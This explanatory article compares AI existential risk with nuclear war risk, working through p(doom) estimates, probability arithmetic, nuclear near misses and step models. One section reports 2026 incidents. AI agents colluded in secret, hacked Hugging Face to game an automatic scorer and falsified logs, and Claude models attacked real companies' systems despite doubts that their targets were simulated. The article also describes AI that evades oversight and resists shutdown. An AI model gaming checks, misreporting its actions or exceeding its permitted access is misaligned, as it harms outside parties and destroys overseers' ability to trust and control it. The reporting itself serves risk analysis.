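# Is Existential Risk from AI Comparable to Nuclear Risk? How the Probabilities Are Estimated and Why They Do Not Reach Zero

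## What is being compared, and in what units

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will kill all humans or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. People who work on AI often estimate this risk as a percentage, called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". They and the journalists who quote them often rank the risk alongside nuclear war. To judge that comparison, a reader has to know which event each number refers to, how many years it covers, and whether it is based on past cases or on someone's judgment.

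### The two dangers

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities the following month. No state has used one in war since. Nine states now hold roughly 12,000 warheads, most of them Russian or American. A large nuclear war could start with a deliberate attack, a conventional war that escalates, or a false alarm that a government mistakes for an attack. Blast, fire and radioactive fallout would kill people directly, and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate enough to ruin harvests in countries that took no part.

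Experts generally worry about two ways AI could cause disaster, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of the AI itself. In the second case, a system whose goals differ from its developers' evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Much of the concern is about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can follow, until one reaches superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Most of the AI danger would therefore come from systems that nobody has built yet, whereas nuclear weapons already exist.

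### The 2023 statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other large-scale risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in the compilation *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*). The signatories included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; and Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind.

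The signatories ranked priorities but gave no probabilities. Someone could sign the statement while believing that nuclear war is far more likely than an AI catastrophe, or far less likely. Later summaries tend to draw a closer comparison than the statement did. For example, Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, describes it as a call to treat AI extinction risk as seriously as nuclear war. When Royle asked Ibrahim how likely extinction was, she answered, "It's not zero", and said that anything more precise would be a guess.

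### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, backed him the same night. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes both posts and a third by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". *Anthropic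 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many readers took Hubinger's reply for a blunder, or for marketing just before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited it in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI. Yet the number was not out of line with earlier estimates. Nolan points out that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

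Axios introduced the posts by Coxon and Hubinger together as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but the two gave different time frames. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. As the story spread, it also lost Hubinger's statements that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was a future superintelligence.

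Critics replied on different grounds. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus accepted that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues think, but denied that their technical work makes them experts on the rest of the scenario. Marcus argued that even if a superintelligence turned hostile, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last person, and he had never seen anyone in that camp do so convincingly. Jake Gold, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI.

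Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That summer, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into real companies' systems. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed them on leaky, badly designed environments.

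Marcus's distinction seems right. The posts are good evidence that senior people at Anthropic sincerely hold these beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are accurate.

### Other people's numbers

Public estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is near the top, at 99.99% according to Axios and 99.999999% according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting group, gave 70% the same year. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes both men. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, but he told CNN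 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

LeCun's estimate is the lowest, below 0.01% according to TechRadar. Axios also quotes him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This contradicts Coxon, who placed AI above every other human activity, presumably including nuclear weapons. Neither man gave a probability for nuclear war, so neither comparison can be checked against a number.

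### What counts as doom

Some people who give a p(doom) mean the death of everyone. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or a world in which people survive but no longer run it. Three terms keep these outcomes apart:

- A global catastrophe kills at least 10% of the world's people, usually within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths.
- Extinction is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Some surveys set the line at fewer than 5,000 survivors.
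- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's future by some other means, such as lasting disempowerment.

The same people give very different numbers for different outcomes. AI specialists in one forecasting project gave a 12% chance that AI kills 10% or more of humanity before 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction (Luckbox, *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in 2023 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead (Bove 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). That same spring he gave about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. People have quoted both numbers as his p(doom).

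A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but more than seven billion people would still be alive. An AI takeover might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people at first. Many nuclear estimates also can't be compared directly with p(doom), because they give the chance that a war happens, whatever its death toll, whereas p(doom) is the chance of a final outcome.

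### How one number changed its meaning

Dario Amodei has given roughly the same range for years, but other people have cited it as the probability of different events. In July 2023 he spoke of a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023). On a podcast that October, he gave a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" (*What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*). That description would cover both extinction and a collapse that most people survived.

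Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and listed Amodei at 10 to 25%. The column then said that the makers of AI see a one in ten, maybe one in five, chance that it "wipes away our species". This lowered the top of the range from 25% to 20% and changed the event from the destruction of humanity to extinction.

Three months later an interviewer asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). He replied, "I really hate that term", and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) again explained the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity. A published summary of his June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that he reaffirmed 10 to 25% for "civilizational collapse". In August 2026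 Royle repeated the 25% and added in brackets that "the future" meant "our existence". By September Axios was listing the 25% among the precedents for Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

Amodei signed the 2023 statement, so he evidently thinks extinction is possible. He did not say in any of these remarks how much of his 10 to 25% he would assign to it, so readers can infer only an upper limit on his probability of extinction.

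### Degrees of belief, with and without conditions

An insurer who says that 1% of the houses in a district flood each year is reporting a frequency, based on counted floods. Nobody can count AI takeovers, so p(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a number. A person who says 10% means, roughly, that the catastrophe seems to them as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Other people can check such judgments only across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 10% chance, about ten of them should happen. A single event that leaves nobody to check the forecast can't be tested this way, which is one reason some critics reject the numbers altogether. Axios observes that inside AI companies, 10% can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

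Estimates of the probability of nuclear war are also largely subjective, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. But forecasters can start from eight decades of crises and false alarms.

Estimates also differ in whether they are conditional. A conditional estimate gives the chance of an event if something else happens first, while an unconditional estimate also accounts for the chance that it doesn't. In the September dispute, Christiano said he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it and do so without more robust alignment. He did not say in that sentence how likely either condition is. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a p(doom) of 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone creating superintelligence.

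If doom can come only through superintelligence, the two kinds of estimate are linked by a multiplication:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom, if superintelligence)

Suppose someone agrees with Irving's 50% and thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years (a made-up figure). Assuming any doom would come immediately after superintelligence, their unconditional p(doom) for those ten years is 10%, close to Hubinger's. In a headline, 50% and 10% would look like a serious disagreement, even though the same person holds both.

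### Converting between years and centuries

Nuclear forecasters often give an annual probability, the chance that war breaks out in a given year if it has not done so already. A p(doom) is usually cumulative: the chance that the event happens at least once in a longer span, if the speaker names a span at all. To convert, call the annual probability *p*. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 - *p*. If *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 - *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The cumulative probability *P* is whatever remains:

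P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |

A risk of 1% a year therefore comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks is accurate enough for small totals, but for a century it would wrongly give 100%.

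The formula can also convert a cumulative probability into an annual one. Hubinger's 10% in ten years equals a steady 1.05% a year. Hinton's 10 to 20% in thirty years equals between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Both men can be quoted as saying "10%", but at that figure Hubinger's annual rate is three times Hinton's.

A steady annual rate suits nuclear war better than AI. Nuclear war is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, in this case the existence of large arsenals. The arrival of AI more capable than humans is a transition risk, which comes from going through a change. Someone who thinks present models are fairly safe and expects superintelligence in the 2030s might put the danger at 0.1% a year for five years and 2% a year for the next five. That also comes to about 10% over the decade, but nearly all of it falls in the second half.

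### Four senses of "comparable"

People who call the two risks comparable may be talking about likelihood, as LeCun was when he ranked AI doom below nuclear holocaust. Comparing likelihoods requires using the same span of years and the same threshold of harm for both risks.

They may instead mean that the disasters would be about equally deadly. Marcus's objection applies to this claim, because he doubts that even a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. The more likely disaster may also be the less deadly one. Suppose, for illustration, that a decade brings a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people and a 0.1% chance that AI kills all eight billion. The expected deaths are then 10 million from nuclear war and 8 million from AI. But only the AI disaster would end the species, so a person who cares about future generations would not treat the two as equal.

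A third meaning is similarity in structure, which covers who controls the technology, how a disaster would unfold, and which safeguards could stop it. Structure matters because two risks with the same probability and death toll could still call for different precautions. Governments own nuclear weapons and have few uses for them besides deterrence and war. Private companies build AI and sell it to more than a billion people, and in loss-of-control scenarios the AI itself takes part in the conflict.

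Finally, people may be asking whether the evidence is equally good. Engineers have measured what nuclear explosions do, and historians can study the crises in which leaders came close to using the weapons. The evidence about a takeover by superintelligent AI consists of incidents in tests of weaker systems, theoretical arguments and the opinions of specialists. A forecaster could reasonably give both dangers a 1% chance per decade and still expect to revise the AI figure by much more after another year of evidence.

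## The historical record: decades without nuclear war, near misses and AI incidents

The most direct evidence about a danger is what has happened so far. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. The nuclear record is long, but it contains no later nuclear wars to count. The AI record covers a few years, and the systems in it are much weaker than the ones people fear.

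### What 81 quiet years can prove

When nuclear weapons were new, many people expected a nuclear war soon unless governments banned the weapons or placed them under international control. Instead, as Avey (2023) points out, even conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have been extremely rare. The early predictions were too pessimistic, but we cannot determine from the record alone by how much.

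Suppose the probability of nuclear war has been the same, *p*, in every year since August 1945. The chance of 81 years in a row without nuclear war is then (1 - *p*)^81.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The right-hand column gives the likelihood of each rate, meaning how probable the decades without nuclear war would be if that rate were correct. This is different from the chance that the rate is correct. If the risk had been 5% a year all along, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would have been about one in sixty. That is possible, but it is a good reason to doubt the 5% rate.

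The low rates are much harder to separate. The record is about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%, so someone who first thought the two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by two to one. To favour it by twenty to one, they would need about 330 years without nuclear war. Yet the two rates imply very different chances of nuclear war over a century, 9.5% and 63%. The rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a record with no events, gives about 1.2% a year, but no formula can make up for how little information the record contains.

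The result also depends on the starting year. A count that begins just after the bombing of Nagasaki leaves out the only nuclear attacks in history. Starting a month earlier would give one nuclear war in 81 years, and the best-fitting rate would be about 1.2% a year instead of zero. One reason to leave out 1945 is that only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate. But by that reasoning the count should start in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first weapon. A 3% annual risk would then have a 10% chance of producing 77 years without nuclear war, compared with 8% for the count from 1945. Someone concerned only with wars big enough to be a global catastrophe might start around 1960, when the arsenals had grown much larger, and would get 13%.

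There is also no reason to think the risk was constant. If it had been 30% in 1962 and 0.2% in every other year, the chance of no nuclear war over the whole period would be 60%, the same as with a steady annual risk of 0.64%. The record therefore limits estimates of the total risk since 1945, but it doesn't show which years were dangerous. It can be used to estimate the risk in 2027 only if that year's risk is close to the past average.

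### Four near misses

With no wars to count, researchers study near misses, incidents that could have led to a nuclear war but did not.

The most serious near miss was probably the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, reports that Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". Stigler treats this as the risk of a nuclear exchange, although a war could have begun, and perhaps ended, with conventional weapons. He also asks how serious the threat was. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later judged that the risk had been small.

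Kennedy knew his own intentions, but he did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, or that Soviet submarines near the blockade each carried a nuclear torpedo. On October 27 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain had ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and that Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, had helped calm him down. Other veterans of the flotilla doubt this account. The depth charges and the torpedo are well documented, but the evidence for the argument on board comes mostly from memories made public decades later.

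On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alarm within minutes. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at night to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Historians are unsure whether that call came during this alarm or during another one, caused by a faulty computer chip, in June 1980.

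On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The alarm and Petrov's report are not in serious doubt, but people disagree about what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Russian officials have said that a launch would have required confirmation from other sources, such as ground radar.

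On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin's commanders took the alert. Relations with Washington were good, and a single rocket does not look like an all-out attack, although some planners expected such an attack to begin with a single high-altitude explosion that would blind the radars.

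### Luck or safeguards

A 2014 report from Chatham House, a London research institute, drew on declassified documents and interviews to argue that the world has been lucky. The report, written by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas and three others, accepted that fear of retaliation is one possible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, but it described occasions when individuals prevented a disaster, often by disobeying protocol. On this reading, the safeguards failed and the right person happened to be present. Petrov thought it mattered that he had a civilian education, unlike the career soldiers he worked with.

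Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reached the opposite conclusion after examining 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved responsibly and carefully, and that none of the incidents came very close to war. On this reading, an officer who questions his instruments is one of the safeguards. Governments put people in the chain of command to catch the machines' mistakes, and Petrov had others above him in that chain.

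Both sides accept most of the same facts. They disagree about what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, which can't be settled from archives. Historians have gone through millions of pages without agreeing on what caused the First World War, as the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* notes, and a war that never happened is even harder to explain.

Some arithmetic narrows the disagreement. If each of Tertrais's 49 cases had the same independent 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been only 0.6%. With a 5% chance per case it would have been 8%, and with a 1% chance, 61%. So the average case was probably not very dangerous, which supports Tertrais. But 49 cases at 1% each, spread over 81 years, still come to about 0.6% a year, a risk that hardly anyone would accept from a power station. The average could also be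 low even if the Cuban missile crisis was very dangerous, because dozens of other cases may have been harmless glitches. And the list is surely incomplete, since governments keep such incidents secret and American archives are far more open than Russian, Chinese or Pakistani ones. Models of accidental war make similar calculations from counts of false alarms, but include more steps between the alarm and the launch.

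### The problem of looking back as a survivor

Another objection to treating a clean record as evidence of safety is that nobody would be here to record a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Because only survivors can examine the record, it is subject to a bias called an observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would destroy the observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

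An example with invented numbers shows how the bias works. Each of 100 inhabited planets has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 50 planets have no eruption, and life survives on about five of the other 50. Of the 55 planets that still have life, only five, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% for the true rate of 50% would greatly underestimate the danger. The deadlier the eruptions, the larger the error, and for events that would certainly end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

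Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects that conclusion. He agrees that, among survivors, the true rate tends to be higher than the observed one, but he argues that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. In the example, life on a planet has a 55% chance of surviving one such period and only a 0.25% chance of surviving ten. If the chance of an eruption were 1% per period instead of 50%, life would have a 91% chance of surviving all ten. Inhabitants who find that their ancestors survived ten periods therefore have strong evidence that the chance of an eruption is not 50%. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency over a long record is a fair guide to the true rate.

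Much of the appeal of the selection effect comes from analogies that Thomas considers misleading. A woman who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes catches only big fish, so she learns nothing from her catch about how many small ones live in the pond. Likewise, a man who seeks out ten centenarians to study their diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them died young. But if he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, he would learn a lot about the diet from their survival. To decide which version resembles the human case, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet with no risk of extinction. She would estimate the rate of eruptions from their observed frequency, just as she would estimate the bias of a coin from many tosses. An Earthling has the same geological evidence, so Thomas sees no reason for her to reach a different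 answer.

The two sides disagree about whether people can count being alive as evidence. One side says they can, because they might not have existed. The other says they must take their existence for granted, because nobody could observe the alternative.

The dispute matters little for nuclear war in general, because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a nuclear war since 1945, and that 95% of such wars would have left historians alive. Among the worlds with historians, 49% would have had a war, which is close to the true 50%. The table of likelihoods therefore still applies to nuclear war in general. The selection effect could matter for the rare war that kills everyone, and for an AI takeover that does the same.

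### The short record of AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the present wave of AI products is about four years old. Even if AI had carried a 10% risk of global catastrophe in each of those years, the chance of getting through all four would have been 66%. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore almost no evidence of safety. A longer record might not help much either, because the systems of 2026 are very different from those of 2022. The remaining evidence comes from AI incidents, including several serious ones in 2026.

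In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By mistake, some of the tasks had no solution. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

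They concluded that the main purpose of the break-in was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could get a passing mark without solving their tasks, and that stealing the answers was less important. Some agents risked their own results to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the same investigation, added that agents were trying to get past the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

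The investigation had limits. It covered only the week from July 7 to July 13, although OpenAI has said that similar messaging began during training in May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after the 13th. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse it.

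Anthropic then searched its own files and reported on July 30 that, in 141,006 test runs where its Claude models might have reached the internet, it had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. That rate, about one incident in 47,000 runs, is one of the few true frequencies in the AI record. But the search missed some relevant runs, and the models lacked the public versions' safeguards. In August Anthropic scanned the missed runs and found a fourth incident. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

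Anthropic examined its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, the test instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

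In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed that their environment was simulated. It withdrew that assessment in September, after closer study convinced its researchers that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite possible harm. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

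The public learned about these incidents within weeks or months, but didn't learn about B-59 for decades. Investigators can also read transcripts of what the agents did and rerun the episodes with changes, which is impossible with the Cuban crisis. It is less clear whether the incidents count as near misses. In 1983 everyone knew what a false alarm could lead to, because Soviet leaders had missiles ready to launch. There is no agreed account of how a break-in during a test would lead to the end of human control, so nobody can say how close the AI incidents came to it. The record is also incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants those companies to log them systematically.

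### Why today's risk may be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's current models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. The argument relied partly on the models being unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, but the report listed as a limitation that this ability might change suddenly as models grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

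Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested only minor changes, which the reviewers say did not alter their conclusions.

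A clean record can therefore come from a lack of ability, as well as from the luck or good safeguards that historians use to explain the nuclear record. Nuclear arsenals could destroy cities throughout the 81 years, so their record is at least a test of the people and procedures around them. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the AI record is barely such a test yet, and the protection that comes from limited ability weakens with every more capable model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

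### What an incident should do to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to turn an incident into a number. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the world is heading for an AI catastrophe. Then an incident occurs that they consider twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. The calculation is easiest with odds:

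1. A 5% probability is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. The incident is twice as likely in the first kind of world, so multiply the first number by two. The odds are now 2 to 19.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 2 / (2 + 19) = 9.5%.

Everything depends on the factor of two. Other factors, applied to the same 5%, give very different results:

| How many times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe | New probability |
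|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 34% |

People who think the incidents revealed little about AI choose a factor close to one. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". If badly sealed test environments explain the incidents, such incidents would be about as common in a world where everything turns out well as in one where it doesn't. Sceptics quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argue that none of the break-ins would have happened without prompting. The developers had asked the models to hack something.

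Others look at how the agents behaved once they were out. Hundreds of them organised themselves to cheat and tried to falsify their records, which is more surprising than a break-in by a program that someone told to break in. A person who would have expected this behaviour only in a world with serious alignment problems will choose a factor well above two. The same person could reasonably choose a lower factor for the Claude incidents, where Anthropic found neither coordination nor concealment.

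How much an AI incident should change someone's risk estimate also depends on what they expected. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon in September, had written in November 2025 that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he was still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published under his username, evhub). Someone who always worried about later, stronger systems may learn little from even a bad failure in 2026. Anyone who fully expected such incidents has already included them in their estimate and should not raise it when they happen.

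An incident can even be reassuring. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If early scares lead companies and governments to act in time, worlds with such scares may do better than worlds without them, and the factor could fall below one.

Applying the factor of two once for each incident is valid only if each incident brings independent information. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so once someone has updated on the first, the others add much less. Doubling the odds four times, which would take 5% to 46%, would therefore overstate the evidence.

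Better research could narrow the range. Anthropic revised its view between July and September, which shows that the right factor for an incident can change as investigators learn more. But Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, writes that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Until such methods exist, two careful people who both start at 5% can read the same transcripts, choose factors of one and ten, and end up with estimates of 5% and 34%.

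## Models that multiply the steps to disaster

Some of the events that could lead to a nuclear war or an AI takeover have happened before, so analysts split a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. As in the formula that links p(doom) to superintelligence, each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps. For example, a false alarm is more likely to start a war during a crisis than in a calm year, so a model that begins with a crisis must use the higher probability.

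### Hellman's four steps

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published a step model of nuclear war in 2008 and later explained it to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Working alone, he kept the problem small by considering only one cause of war, a new crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Hellman's estimate | Basis | Annual probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
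| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years | 6% |
| The event becomes a major crisis | 33% | One of the three did | 2% |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10 to 50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 0.2 to 1% |
| Nuclear use grows into full-scale war | 10 to 50% | Judgement | 0.02 to 0.5% |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.

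Multiplied together, the first two rows give only the rate of crises. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had counted ten events, he would have multiplied 20% by one in ten and got the same 2%. The estimate therefore depends on a single crisis, and one crisis in 50 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman himself thought 1% or 4% could be defended.

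Hellman had no data for the step from crisis to nuclear use, so he looked at what people thought at the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared he would not live through the week. Bundy thought the chance was about 1%. Hellman left out the low end of this range because Kennedy's advisers did not know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and had given little thought to battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a sensible reason, but using Bundy's 1% would have reduced the lower estimate for nuclear use from 0.2% to 0.02% a year.

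Hellman suspected that Kennedy and McNamara had meant full-scale war, which would make the last step unnecessary. He included it anyway, "to avoid being seen as alarmist". Over a 78-year lifetime, his figures give a 15 to 50% chance of nuclear use and a chance of full-scale war between 1.5% and one in three.

Hellman called the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war. It is a lower bound only if his figures for Cuba are not too high.

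Hellman's call for more research eventually led Congress to order a study of nuclear risk, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the US government. By then he preferred a simpler method for a first estimate. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) argued that a 10% annual risk of full-scale war was almost surely too high, because the chance of 60 years without a nuclear war would have been less than one in 500. He thought 0.1% was too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before such a war. That left about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3%.

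The upper limit comes from the historical record, but the lower one is an intuition. The record can't establish it, because 81 years without nuclear war also fit a risk of 0.1% a year very well. The new range is also mostly higher than the one from his four steps, and overlaps it only between 0.3% and 0.5%.

### War by false alarm

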